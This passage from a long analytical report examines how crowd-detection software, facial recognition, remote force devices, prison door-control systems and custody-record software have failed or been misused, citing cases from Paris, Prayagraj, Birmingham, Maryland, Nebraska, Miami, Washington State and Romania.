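No overcrowding alert in the trial led to an intervention. The Comité d'évaluation thought that officers would have noticed a serious crowd without the software, since Paris had an extraordinary number of police during the Games. The trial is therefore a poor test of what the software could do for an understaffed force. SNCF left the software off in stations where nobody could respond within a few minutes, because even a correct alert would have been useless there.

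Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, observes that the software attracted great attention before the Games but contributed little to their security, according to both parliament and the evaluators. The French Sénat considered the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping or dropping the system, though it saw arguments for a longer trial. The Assemblée nationale has since returned to the question for the 2030 Winter Games. A longer trial would be worthwhile if it includes ordinary weekends with ordinary staffing and counts the incidents the software misses.

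### The Kumbh Mela crush

In Prayagraj, too few police were available when the crowd became dangerous. Before dawn on 29 January 2025, pilgrims heading for the meeting point of the Ganges and Yamuna were caught in a crush. Officials reported 37 deaths. A BBC (2025) investigation verified 82 deaths and found evidence of four separate crushes that day, although the state's chief minister had acknowledged one.

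The organisers had promoted the event as a "Digital Maha Kumbh". PTI's *AI-based surveillance to boost safety of pilgrims at Kumbh Mela* reports some 2,750 cameras, about 250 of them with AI, while the German broadcaster DW puts the number with AI at more than 300. By either count, only about one camera in ten could raise an alert by itself, and the rest relied on somebody looking at the right screen.

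If two officials' accounts are right, AI cameras at India's Kumbh festival detected the crowd surges, but the police response failed. A senior official, speaking anonymously, said the cameras had sent timely alerts about surges "from every junction", but too few police were on the ground to stop people forming a jam, according to Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025). A police official said that while officers rushed to the first crush, another began across the river, where few officers were left to control it.

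Their account is plausible, but both men worked for the authorities under criticism, who had an interest in showing that their equipment was good. The families' evidence is harder to reconcile with it. Relatives of five people who died near one gate, three to four kilometres from the first crush, told the BBC that they had sat beside the bodies from morning until evening and nobody came. The cameras there may have raised alerts that staff could not answer, or no alerts at all. A log of the time and place of each alert, compared with the times of police movements, would largely settle the question. The state appointed a judicial commission that was supposed to report within a month. Almost a year later it was still taking statements, according to Hindustan Times' *Finalise compensation for Mahakumbh stampede victim within 30 days* (2026).

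If the system missed the surge, more cameras would help next time. If it detected the surge but nobody could act, the organisers should spend the money on stewards, wider paths and a way of slowing arrivals kilometres away. Legal scholar Tracy Hresko Pearl, whom ThePrint quotes, calls crowd disasters "easy to predict, and inexpensive to prevent". The gate arithmetic supports her on prediction. Prevention is harder at a festival where tens of millions of people want to bathe at the same spot at the same hour, though the organisers know that hour in advance and can expect the crowd without cameras.

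### A match that never took place

Police also assess crowds before they gather, and a mistake at that stage can stop people from attending. On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any Maccabi supporters present. The city's Safety Advisory Group, a panel that includes councillors and considers the safety of large events, had barred them on advice from West Midlands Police. The evidence included an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place. The error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot.

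A week before the game, the home secretary had ordered an inspection of police advice to safety advisory groups. HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter from the police inspectorate, covered the Birmingham case first. The review found eight inaccuracies in the force's report, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told MPs that the West Ham error came from a Google search and that his force had not used AI. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that he corrected this in a letter on the day of the inspectorate's findings.

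The chatbot accounts for only one of the eight errors. The force had also greatly exaggerated the disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, including the number of Dutch police deployed. The review blamed confirmation bias and did not find that antisemitism had motivated the force, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). Confirmation bias would explain why nobody took a minute to look up the West Ham match. The team would probably have checked the fixture list if the invented match had contradicted what it already believed.

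The invented match probably did not change the outcome. Without it, the panel would still have had the inflated account of Amsterdam and would have faced the same political pressure, if there was any. Jewish News' *Ex-police chief and three other officers under investigation* quotes a parliamentary committee that could not conclude "with any confidence that the decision was not politically influenced".

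The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired in January 2026. In August the Independent Office for Police Conduct announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. The staff member is alleged to have obtained inaccurate information using AI, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police scandal must not be repeated, warn Jewish leaders*. The investigation has not yet made findings against any of them. Several people more senior than the staff member handled the document before it reached the panel.

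### Cameras on the way to a march

In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, around an anti-immigration march in central London. The force told Reuters that it had intelligence about a possible threat to public safety from someone attending. It put the cameras at approach points, not on the march route.

Finding people who intend violence is a stronger justification for facial recognition than a general wish to see who attends. Such people are hard to spot among thousands, and stopping them on the way is safer than chasing them through a packed street. The Metropolitan Police also argues that the software deletes passers-by's facial data almost immediately, and that about 80% of Londoners support its use of facial recognition. But that figure covers its use in London generally, and people who support it in a shopping street may feel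 differently about its use at a demonstration.

Civil liberties groups and protest organisers both objected. Big Brother Watch argued that a biometric identity check must not become a condition of free speech. Keeping the cameras off the route does little to answer this objection, because most marchers have to walk through the approaches. A low rate of false alerts does little to answer it either. People who have done nothing wrong may stay at home because they do not want police cameras to scan them at a political event. Their absence does not appear in the figures, but it harms the protest even if the software never makes a mistake.

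Intelligence about one person justifies searching a march for that person and perhaps a few associates, but it does not by itself justify searching for everyone on the Met's usual watchlist of about 17,000. A short list would also produce fewer false alerts, which can do more damage at a protest than elsewhere. Officers who surround an innocent marcher in front of his friends may start the disorder they came to prevent.

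### Force from a distance

All the systems described so far leave the use of force to people who are present, but some newer machines let a person apply it remotely. In September 2022 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had installed a remotely controlled launcher at a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. Two months later the Associated Press described similar launchers above the Al-Aroub refugee camp. They could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software from the Israeli company Smart Shooter tracks a target, and a soldier decides whether to fire. The army said it was examining the Hebron system for dispersing crowds and that this did not involve live ammunition.

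Supporters argue that a soldier out of range of stones has less reason to shoot in fear. That is a real advantage, because frightened soldiers with rifles kill people. Palestinian residents and human rights groups replied that force becomes easier to use when the user risks nothing, and that the army was testing weapons on people who had no say. Deciding between these views would require at least data on how often the launchers fire and whom they injure, compared with soldiers doing the same job on foot.

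Drones can carry irritants too. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from them during the Gaza border protests of 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana used them the same way against protesting farmers in February 2024. Officials in neighbouring Punjab complained that the drones had crossed into their state. In the United States, Florida agreed in 2025 to fund a school trial of drones from the Texas company Campus Guardian Angel. Remote pilots would fly the drones at a gunman and could use pepper spray. Most police drones still carry only cameras. At the Kumbh Mela the authorities used them to watch the crowd, and at one Olympic site east of Paris police sent them to check the software's alerts.

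Ground robots have rarely been used to apply force. In 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots this way in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after protests.

### Delay, lost links and the wrong person

A remote operator sees the scene slightly late. If the video takes a third of a second to arrive, and the operator's reaction and the projectile's flight bring the total delay to one second, a man walking at 1.4 metres a second will have moved 1.4 metres. In a crowd of two people per square metre, neighbours stand about 0.7 metres apart, so somebody else may now be where he was. Sponge-tipped bullets can blind or kill someone they hit in the head. Tracking software reduces the aiming error by following the target, but it can start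 to follow the wrong person when people cross in front of one another.

Tear gas affects everyone in the area, and aerial video may not show which exits are open. In October 2022, after a football match at the Kanjuruhan stadium in Indonesia, police fired tear gas at spectators, who fled to narrow or closed exits. The crush and the gas killed 135 people. Those officers were in the stadium and fired by hand. A drone pilot several streets away would know even less about which gates were open. Gas that drives 2,000 people towards a four-metre exit produces the jam described above within seconds.

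The radio link can also fail. Designers should make a wall-mounted launcher stop firing automatically when this happens, but a drone has no equally harmless option. It can hover until its battery runs low, fly home over the crowd or land among people who may be angry with the police, and each of these is dangerous if it is carrying gas canisters. The operator has to choose one before the flight, because the drone can't receive new orders once the link is lost.

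### Could someone else take control?

Takeover is the gravest of these risks, and security research has shown that it is technically possible. In 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed serious weaknesses in robots from Unitree, a Chinese company that sells robot dogs and humanoids worldwide. An older robot dog had an undocumented remote-access service that could have let outsiders look through its cameras and steer it. A separate flaw in several newer models let an attacker within wireless range take full control, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would distribute the updates.

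These are commercial robots without weapons, but police buy from the same market. Nottinghamshire Police in England was trying out a Unitree robot dog that year to look into dangerous places before officers went in. If such a robot were hijacked, it could show a gunman where the officers were standing. If the police had mounted an irritant spray on it, the hijacker might be able to use that too.

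Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an outsider took over an armed police drone, launcher or robot and turned it on its operators. The nearest well-known event was a military accident in October 2007, when an automated anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise. Official accounts pointed to a mechanical fault. The absence of documented police cases is only modestly reassuring, because very few armed police machines existed until recently, few forces have them now, and those that do seldom publish their faults.

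## Prison doors under computer control

Prisons have locked and unlocked people by remote control for decades, while few police forces own a machine that can use force from a distance. Remote control lets one person in a control room manage dozens of doors, so officers don't have to walk round the wing with keys. But mistakes are hard to reverse, because a prisoner may be out of his cell before anyone notices that his door has opened.

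### From the screen to the bolt

A typical control-room screen shows a plan of the wing. When an officer selects a door to open, the computer sends the command over the prison's network to a *programmable logic controller*, a rugged computer also used to run factory machinery. Many times a second, the controller reads the signals from its doors, runs its program and switches its outputs on or off. The program includes rules called interlocks, such as one that prevents both doors of an entrance lobby from opening at once. If the rules allow the command, the controller sends current to the lock, and a motor or an electromagnet draws back the bolt.

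Doors also send signals back to the control system. Typically one switch senses whether the door is shut and another senses whether the bolt is in place. Officers need both signals because a door can be shut without being locked.

| Door switch | Bolt switch | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | Locked | The door is secure |
| Shut | Unlocked | The door looks secure, but a push will open it |
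| Open | Unlocked | The door is open |
| Open | Locked | The bolt has come out with the door ajar, or a switch is faulty |

Switches wear out, doors sag and wires break. Designers can limit the danger by having current flow only when the door is secure, so that a broken wire makes the door show as open rather than locked. That is the safer error, but if bad switches make 10 of a prison's 200 doors show as open all day, officers learn to ignore those ten and may overlook an eleventh that really is open. They also can't tell from the screen whether a prisoner has opened one of the ten. Even if all the locks work, officers have less control over the doors, and somebody has to walk to each doubtful one and pull it.

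### Fire and escape

A *fail-safe* lock opens when it loses power, and a *fail-secure* lock stays shut. An office fire exit should be fail-safe, because the people inside must be able to get out. On a cell block, fail-safe locks would release everyone whenever the power and its backup failed. Fail-secure locks prevent that, but prisoners then depend on staff to free them in a fire.

In 1930 a fire at the Ohio Penitentiary killed 322 prisoners, many of them in cells that guards had not unlocked in time. If one officer with a key needs 15 seconds for each cell, opening a wing of 48 cells takes 12 minutes. Four officers could do it in three minutes if four are on duty at night and each has a key, but smoke may kill prisoners sooner than that.

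A command that opens every cell in a wing at once, often called *group release*, makes fail-secure locks more acceptable. The outer doors can stay locked while prisoners move to a yard or another wing. Some jails also use the command in their daily routines. At the Turner Guilford Knight jail in Miami, staff used it for quick head counts in ordinary dormitory-style units, according to the Miami Herald's *Video shows security breach, inmate attack at Miami-Dade jail*.

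Group release has to be quick to use in a fire and hard to set off by accident. A prompt asking the officer to confirm the command helps prevent accidents and might add two seconds, which is little compared with 12 minutes of turning keys. A routine group-release button is harder to justify on the controls for a wing whose prisoners must never mix. Such a wing still needs an emergency release, but designers can keep it separate from the buttons officers use every day.

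### Five hundred locks in Maryland

Shortly after midnight on Saturday 27 April 2013, about 500 cell locks opened at once at the main jail in Montgomery County, Maryland, which held about 1,000 people. Many locks had also opened the previous Tuesday, according to the Washington Examiner's *About 500 locks open inside Montgomery County jail*. Chasmar (2013) reported in the Washington Times that the jail called in extra staff and about 20 police cars formed a perimeter. Staff reset the locks within an hour, and no prisoner tried to escape.

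The other doors, including those to the outside, had stayed locked. It probably also helped that most prisoners would have been in bed at that hour. Arthur Wallenstein, the county's director of corrections, suspected the software, because the county had been replacing the jail's electronic system for several years. Latin Times reported that a computer glitch had activated an emergency release meant for fires and evacuations. This would explain why the cells opened while the outer doors stayed locked, but Wallenstein still said that weekend that the cause was unknown.

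The jail had lost control of its doors, probably by accident. It had little choice but to keep running with the undiscovered fault between Tuesday and Saturday, because a county can't easily house 1,000 prisoners elsewhere. Wallenstein took little comfort from the quiet outcome, saying that "staff must believe the locks will work."

### Sixteen cells and two wrong doors in Nebraska

A much smaller opening led to more harm at the Tecumseh State Correctional Institution in Nebraska. Shortly before ten in the morning on 7 September 2018, cell doors opened in a gallery of 16 single cells in the prison's restrictive housing, where prisoners typically spend at least 23 hours a day in their cells. No staff were on the gallery. Officers ordered the men to stay inside, but they came out and refused to go back. One or more of them attacked and seriously injured another prisoner. When staff used chemical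 agents to clear the gallery, the prisoners resisted and started a fire in a cell. They gave in as an emergency team prepared to enter.

The Nebraska Department of Correctional Services' *Incident resolved after inmates refuse to return to cells, one inmate assaulted* (2018) says the doors were "opened in error" and the cause was under investigation. Either an officer's mistake or a software fault could fit that description, so the case is weaker evidence of a malfunction than the Maryland case. It also suggests how much the harm depends on who is behind the doors. Tecumseh kept these men apart because it considered them dangerous, and prisoners had killed four others there in riots in 2015 and 2017, according to the Associated Press' *Nebraska prison cell doors suddenly open, sparking fracas*.

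The following spring, opening a single wrong door led to serious injuries. On 21 March 2019, a staff member was returning a prisoner to his cell when someone opened the wrong door. A second prisoner stabbed the staff member several times with a homemade weapon, and the prisoner being escorted kicked the victim in the head, according to the Nebraska Department of Correctional Services' *TSCI staff member treated for injuries resulting from assault* (2019). On 8 April, someone opened a cell door instead of a shower door, and the prisoner who came out attacked two staff members. The department's director blamed human error. The equipment had apparently worked, but an officer had commanded it to open the wrong door.

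Because of the mistake, the prison also locked down the whole 194-bed unit from the evening of 8 April until the morning of the 13th, and prisoners had no visits, showers or time in the yard. Staff searched almost 200 prisoners and their cells and found two weapons. The Nebraska Office of Inspector General of Corrections' *Report on Modified Operations and Strip Search Complaints* (2019) adds that prisoners could not phone anyone, including their lawyers, for more than two days, although the department's central office had said that legal calls were allowed.

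Afterwards the electronic security company changed the software so that opening a door took two steps. The department also recommended earpieces for staff who deal with prisoners, and said that staff repeat radio instructions back to the sender. The two-step command can catch a slip of the finger, but it does little when an officer has misheard the door number, because he will confirm the door he believes his colleague asked for. Repeating the instruction gives the colleague at the door a chance to correct him.

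### Two openings in Miami

The Turner Guilford Knight jail had tried a confirmation step six years earlier. On 20 May 2013, while the jail was installing new door controls in a $1.4 million security upgrade, the group release function opened the cells in K-81, a maximum-security wing of single-occupancy cells. The officers on duty insisted that nobody had pressed the button. No fight followed. Technicians then added a second prompt.

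On the night of 13 June the doors opened again. All 48 were open for less than five minutes, according to the Associated Press report *Security breach investigated at Miami-Dade jail*. In that time several prisoners, apparently armed with homemade knives, went after Kenneth Williams, a reputed gang leader awaiting trial. Williams jumped from the upper floor, breaking an ankle and a vertebra.

A technical fault could explain both openings. The equipment was new, and officers again denied pressing the button. They said the lighting on the control panel had stopped at the moment of the malfunction. Locks had also opened twice that spring in Montgomery County's jail, which was replacing its electronics too. But the fault appeared only in K-81, and it would have had to get past the new prompt or begin in the controller, where the prompt made no difference.

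There is more evidence that someone gave the command. A review of the jail's computer recorded the cause as "operator" error. Surveillance video shows two prisoners striding out as soon as the doors opened, one apparently handing over or receiving a weapon. The corrections director, Tim Ryan, called this suspicious, and Williams's lawyer found it hard to imagine that no insider had helped. But the attackers may not have needed a tip-off. Williams also had a blade, and prisoners in K-81 had known since 20 May that their doors might open without warning, which gave anyone with a grudge 24 days to prepare.

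An entry in the computer record that attributes a command to the operator may mean only that the command came through the control panel. If so, the entry would be the same whether an officer confirmed the command carelessly, opened the doors on purpose, or touched nothing while the panel registered a false press. An intruder who had taken over the panel's computer might also leave that entry, though none of the published evidence points to one.

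A command through the panel therefore seems likelier than a fault in the controller, but the evidence does not establish who gave it or why. Video of the control room at that moment would help far more than the log. According to CBS News' *Security Breach At Dade Jail Blamed On "Human Error"*, the county's corrections department and the state attorney's office were conducting a criminal investigation in August 2013, and the department warned that information already in the press might be incomplete.

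Other prisons can learn from the door openings at K-81 without knowing who caused them. After the first opening, Miami-Dade added a prompt to a command that the wing did not need for its daily routine. It could instead have removed the command from the wing's ordinary controls and kept a separate release for fires, which would have guarded against a careless officer and made a corrupt one easier to identify.

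### Back to keys

A breakdown can also leave the doors shut until someone unlocks them with a key. Gorosko reports in *Computer Failure Affects Prison Door-Control System* that this happened in about March 2006 at Garner Correctional Institution, a high-security prison in Connecticut. Officers locked all inmates in their cells, stopped visits and worked the doors by hand. The lockdown lasted 18 hours, and a technician had to come from Ohio to repair the system. The prison was less than 14 years old, but its warden already regarded the door computer as antiquated.

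After a part failed in June 2017 in the 1987 locking system at Halawa Correctional Facility in Hawaii, officers opened and closed the doors of one housing module with keys. A similar failure elsewhere in the prison in 2014 had led to a $235,000 temporary repair. The Hawaii Department of Public Safety's *Halawa Correctional Facility Assessing Electronic Locking System Power Failure* (2017) reports that a $9.8 million replacement was under way and that the broken module was next in line. The department had sent 248 prisoners to the American mainland to clear space for the work.

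Middle River Regional Jail in Virginia took more than a week to recover from a failure of its door access control system. Graham, in *Middle River Regional Jail staff working through door access control system failure*, reports that the jail found the critical failure on 17 February and restored its master control room that evening. Bad weather then stopped work on the remaining systems until the 19th, and an unrelated power unit failed the following Monday. In the meantime, staff ran all remote door control from a single point and kept prisoners under restrictions so that the equipment could be reached.

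All three failures were accidents, and in each case the manual fallback worked. Officials said the public was safe, which is plausible because the doors were shut. It is less clear that the prisoners were safe. At Garner, 455 of the 562 people held there that April were mental health prisoners, for whom 18 hours locked in a cell may be harmful. An outage can also disable group release, so in a fire officers would have to unlock every cell with a key. During such an outage, a prison needs more staff than usual on its wings, day and night, and they need to have practised with the keys.

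### Reaching the doors from outside

In October 2011, the security researchers Teague Newman, Tiffany Rad and John Strauchs told a conference in Miami that outsiders could often reach prison door controllers, which are supposed to be inaccessible to them, through connected computers. Security Magazine's *Flaw Found in US Prisons' Computerized Security Systems* (2011) reported their warning. The researchers had begun work after a warden asked Strauchs to investigate why all the cell doors on a prison's death row had opened by themselves, according to Marketplace. Schneier's *Remotely Opening Prison Doors* quotes their finding that every prison system they surveyed had an internet connection.

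The researchers found a weakness but did not show that anyone had used it. Their survey is also 15 years old, and prisons that have replaced their door systems since then may have closed the old connections or added new ones. It is easy to see why a prison would add one. A remote link might have let Garner's technician start work without leaving Ohio. But the prison would then have had to secure that link every day for a repair it might need once in several years.

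The closest documented case to a remote attack on prison doors happened in January 2022, when criminals infected the computers of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, with ransomware, which blocks access to data or systems until the victim pays. The automatic doors at the county's Metropolitan Detention Center briefly stopped working, and officers had to unlock cells by hand, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Locks Down US Prison*. The attack did not open any doors, and the published accounts of the openings in Maryland, Nebraska and Miami do not identify an outside attacker.

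The jail housed about 1,200 people and went into lockdown on 5 January. StateScoop (2022) reports that the county's lawyers had to tell a federal court that the jail no longer complied with the terms of a 1995 lawsuit over its conditions. Keys had solved the problem with the doors, but the attack had also cut off the security cameras, and the county considered it unsafe to let prisoners out of their cells without cameras.

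## Errors and tampering in custody records

A prison can also release someone too early because his record wrongly shows that his sentence is over, even if the doors work properly. Staff cannot remember when each of a thousand prisoners is due out, so they rely on a date in a database. If a programming mistake, a typing error or a false entry changes that date, it changes how long the prisoner is held.

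### How a release date is worked out

The court sets the length of the sentence. The prison service then subtracts the days the prisoner spent in jail awaiting trial and any credits he earns. In Washington State, prisoners earn credits called "good time" by behaving well and by joining work and education programmes, and local jails award them too, according to the Washington State Department of Corrections (2015).

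It is difficult to decide which credit applies to which part of a prison sentence. Washington state courts add extra time, called a sentencing enhancement, for actions such as using a gun. Talking Points Memo's *More Than 3,000 Washington Prisoners Mistakenly Freed Early* explains that state law does not let good behaviour shorten this extra time.

Suppose a court gives a man 1,200 days for a robbery and 300 more for the gun he carried. Good-time credit can cut the robbery term by up to a third, and he earns the full third. He has already spent 150 days in jail, and he starts the rest of his sentence on 1 January 2024.

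| | Credit on the robbery only (correct) | Credit on the whole sentence (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Total sentence | 1,500 days | 1,500 days |
| Good time | 400 days | 500 days |
| Already served | 150 days | 150 days |
| Left to serve | 950 days | 850 days |
| Release date | 8 August 2026 | 30 April 2026 |

The wrong rule releases him 100 days early. The error is the credit rate multiplied by the enhancement (⅓ × 300 days), so it is the same for everyone with that rate and enhancement, however long the rest of the sentence. Release dates for prisoners without an enhancement are correct.

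A tired clerk might make this mistake in one file but not the next, and a colleague could notice the inconsistency, whereas software makes it every time. The program doesn't crash, and 30 April looks as plausible as 8 August. The prisoner probably doesn't know the correct date either, and if he does, he has little reason to point out the mistake.

### Thirteen years of early releases

In July 2002, Washington State's Supreme Court ruled that the state had to credit prisoners for good time earned in county jails. The Washington State Department of Corrections changed its software that month, but the new code applied the credits in the wrong order, according to the department's *"Good Time" Compliance Timeline*. The department began releasing prisoners with sentence enhancements too early.

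As many as 3,200 people were released early over the next 13 years, about 3% of everyone the state released, Northwest News Network reports. The median release was 49 days early, and the earliest was about 600 days early. Other counts range from nearly 3,000 to 3,700. The number is uncertain partly because some people with enhancements had correct release dates. When the Washington State Department of Corrections reviewed 1,530 releases from the last four years of the error, it found that 399 of the people had never owed any more time.

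With only 3% of releases affected, spot checks could easily have missed the problem. A supervisor who recalculated 20 random releases by hand would have had a 54% chance of finding no errors (0.97²⁰). Checking the dates against another computer might not have helped either. The department replaced its old mainframe during those years, and the defect carried over to the new system, according to a HackerNoon blog post that draws on the official investigation. If so, both systems would have produced the same wrong dates.

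A victim's family found the error in December 2012. Worried that the offender was about to be released, they calculated his release date themselves and told the department that he was getting too much credit. The department took three years to correct the software. HeraldNet's *Heads will roll over prison scandal* reports that it delayed the fix 16 times.

Governor Jay Inslee announced the error in December 2015 and hired two former federal prosecutors to investigate. One of them, Carl Blackstone, blamed bad legal advice, indifference to public safety and bureaucratic inertia, according to Jenkins in *'Incompetence' And 'Inexplicable Failure' Led To Early Release Of Inmates*. The advice came from a state lawyer, who had told the department it did not need to recalculate other prisoners' dates by hand while it waited for the new code. In May 2016, Republican state senators published their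 own report, which also blamed Inslee and a former corrections secretary, according to the Associated Press.

The legal advice looks especially poor because it saved so little work. The 1,530 releases in the department's review average just over one a day statewide, so a small team could have calculated the dates by hand. After the announcement, the Washington Governor's Office stopped all releases of affected prisoners until staff had done a hand calculation for each one. The software fix was due about two weeks later.

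Two people died because of the delay. In May 2015, a man whom the state had released too early shot and killed a 17-year-old in Spokane. That November, another man released too early crashed a car and killed his passenger. Both men were due out within three months, but they would still have been in prison on the days of the deaths if the state had calculated their release dates correctly.

Most of the others did not have to return to custody because, under an earlier court ruling, the state generally counted each day they had spent in the community as a day served. By late December, officials had identified seven people who still had time to serve and had returned five of them to custody.

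### Days that the software could not count

The same kind of fault can keep people in prison too long. In 2019 Arizona passed a law that let some people convicted of drug offences earn three days of credit for every seven they served, if they completed certain programmes. The ordinary rate was one day for every six. Someone who earned the higher rate throughout a 1,000-day sentence would serve 700 days instead of about 857.

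The corrections department's software could not calculate the new credit. In February 2021 whistleblowers told KJZZ, a public radio station in Phoenix, that Arizona was holding hundreds of prisoners past their proper release dates. The department confirmed the software problem and said its staff were calculating the credit by hand.

Prisoners held too long have reason to complain, but they have to persuade an official whose screen shows a later release date. Many other prisoners also believe they should already be out. An official who uses the same software to check the complaint will repeat the error.

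### Mistakes made one at a time

In England and Wales, officials have focused mainly on human error. HMPPS counted 262 prisoners released in error in the year to March 2025, up from 115 the year before. In October 2025 Chelmsford prison freed a man convicted of sexual assault instead of handing him to immigration officials, and police took two days to find him. The government ordered an independent review.

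Clerical errors, such as mistakes in the tagging orders that courts type by hand, are scattered, so a supervisor who finds one learns little about where the others are. When software applies a wrong rule, programmers can correct it for all future cases at once and search the database for everyone it affected. Washington could list its enhancement cases within days, so difficulty in finding the errors does not excuse its failure to correct them in 2012.

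The two kinds of error can also combine. In September 2024 the government began to release many prisoners after 40% of their sentences but excluded certain offences, including breaking a restraining order. Courts had recorded 37 convictions for that offence under a law that Parliament had since replaced. The exclusions did not cover the old law, so all 37 prisoners went free by mistake. Recording the convictions under the current law, or extending the exclusions to the old one, would have prevented the releases.

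### The prisoner at the kiosk

Romanian prisons have terminals on which prisoners can file requests, book visits and check their accounts. The terminals connect to a national platform that also records the days prisoners earn towards early release. In the summer of 2025, a prisoner at Târgu Jiu, near the end of a sentence of almost ten years for financial crime, logged in to one of these terminals with a staff member's administrator account.

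Dumitrescu's *Romanian inmate hacks into prison IT system, modifies sentences for others* summarises a chronology from the prison officers' union, SNPP, the source of most of what is known about the case. At first the inmate only viewed records of room occupancy, prisoners' movements and leave. From 14 August he changed financial records, deleting purchases, altering amounts and inventing payments so that he and others could spend money they did not have. According to the union, he also recorded more days served than he had completed. The union identified 15 prisoners who had gained money, visits or shorter sentences, and put his total time on the system at more than 300 hours.

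An employee in the accounts department noticed that a prisoner's purchases had not reduced his balance. Risky Bulletin's *Prisoner hacks prison IT system, goes wild!*, a newsletter summary of Romanian reports, says the prisoner's account held five million lei (about $1.15 million) and that he was spending up to 10,000 lei a month, almost three times the minimum wage. The prison had missed earlier chances to catch him. According to the union, two supervisors and a shift manager had passed on rumours from prisoners about altered balances, and an informant had reported the breach a week before its discovery.

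Năstase (2025), in *JustMin says security breach at Targu Jiu Penitentiary 'immediately' stopped*, reports that the justice minister, Radu Marinescu, rejected claims of a cover-up on 15 October. Marinescu said there was no evidence that any prisoner had been released or had been able to alter sentences or privileges. The union replied that prisoners had been able to change "essentially everything".

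The two accounts may disagree less about sentences than they seem to. A prisoner who adds 30 earned days to his record goes home a month early without changing his sentence, so a minister could truthfully say that nobody had altered a sentence. The union's claims about visits and money are harder to reconcile with the minister's account. Both sides also had something to gain, since the union was attacking the prison administration's management and the minister was defending it.

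Later findings supported the union's claim that the prison had protected the system badly. Dumitrescu reports in *Romanian hacker inmate reportedly helped by officer to log into prison system* that the prison inspectorate found an officer had supplied the login. The account carried rights unrelated to the officer's duties, several people could use one shared account, and staff, including the IT coordinator, had been negligent. The inspectors also found that the prison had reported the incident late, which fits poorly with the minister's claim that the breach had been stopped immediately. The prison lost its director and the deputy in charge of security over the delay.

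These findings show how the prisoner got in, but not whether he changed anyone's release date. To find out, officials would have to compare the earned days on the platform with the original work sheets and court papers for all 15 prisoners. Cybersecurity Help's *Romanian inmate hacks national prison system, alters sentences and inmate accounts* reports that prosecutors opened a criminal investigation.

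### Why the money gave him away

For those weeks the platform worked as designed, but under the control of a man it was supposed to help imprison. He did not need to tamper with a lock. If a false credit brings a release date forward, the officer who opens the gate that day is following procedure, and the prisoner has a genuine release paper.

The false balances were discovered because payments are also recorded outside the prison's database. A family's payment goes through a bank, and the prison shop has to pay for its stock. When accounts staff add up these figures, the total should match the balances on the platform. An invented million creates a mismatch because editing the platform doesn't change the bank's records.

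No bank keeps a matching record of the days a prisoner earns off his sentence. A supervisor may have signed a sheet showing who worked in the laundry in March, but somebody has to compare it with the custody record to find a false entry. If the prisoner had only credited himself with a few extra days and left the accounts alone, he might have been released on a false date without anyone noticing.

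The family in Washington provided the same sort of check by doing their own arithmetic from the sentence and the law, so the department's faulty code could not affect their answer. A backup is not independent in this way, because it copies false entries along with true ones. Logs of who changed what can help, but in Romania the log would have shown an authorised account making permitted changes.

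### When the records survive but nobody can use them

On 29 July 2026 a ransomware attack hit several workstations and servers at the same Romanian prison administration, according to its *Comunicat de presă* (Administrația Națională Penitenciarelor, 2026), issued that day. As a precaution the administration shut down IMSWeb, its main application for prisoner records, along with the kiosks, the prisoners' telephones, the portal for booking visits and the links between prisons. It stopped routine prisoner transfers and planned to hold court appearances by video from the next day.

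The intruders had been in the network since around midnight. They started encrypting files at about seven in the morning, and the first alert about an unavailable system came at 7.15, according to Deșteptarea's *România digitală, episodul următor*. By 7.50 the administration had ordered all its prisons to isolate themselves from one another, and staff had physically disconnected the equipment by ten o'clock.

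On 30 July the administration said that preliminary checks had found the prisoner records and their backups unaffected, though the attack had damaged some secondary databases. It also said that essential work was unaffected and that prisoners still had all their legal rights, although it had stopped transfers and switched off the prisoners' phones the day before. Libertatea's *Atac cibernetic devastator după o greșeală stupidă cu o parolă* adds that prisoners could not use the money in their accounts. It also repeats a claim from unnamed sources that the attackers got in through an administrator's weak password. The administration had not confirmed how they got in.

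The administration had its first alert about 15 minutes after the encryption began, whereas the prisoner at Târgu Jiu had edited records for weeks. An intruder who wanted to free someone would have no reason to encrypt anything. He would change one date and leave, and the next backup would preserve the change. The administration therefore had reason to check at least the upcoming release dates against the courts' own papers before reconnecting the prisons, even though the database appeared intact.

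## Cameras and wiretap systems taken over by outsiders

An intruder who only wants to watch doesn't have to change anything in a system, and may go unnoticed for years. Outsiders can take over street cameras this way, as well as the systems telephone companies use to pass calls and call records to the police.

### A network that somebody else paid for

An army can watch an enemy's capital by hacking the cameras already there instead of sending drones and agents. Peter W. Singer, a military researcher at the New America Foundation, considers hacked cameras cheaper and easier to use than satellites or high-altitude drones, and stealthier than drones, according to ASIS International's *Nation-States Use Compromised Surveillance Cameras for Targeting, Report Says*.

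Police and traffic departments usually put cameras where a spy would want them, such as at junctions, stations and the approaches to government buildings. They connect the cameras to a control room so that one person can call up any street in the city, and an outsider who gets into the control system can do the same. Someone who breaks into a single device, such as a roadside plate reader, gets only what that device has recorded.

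The volume of video once gave some protection against outsiders who broke into a camera network. Ten thousand cameras record 240,000 hours of video a day, and watching all of it would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Software can now search footage for a person or a vehicle in real time, a job that once took teams of analysts weeks or months, according to the Associated Press's *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*.

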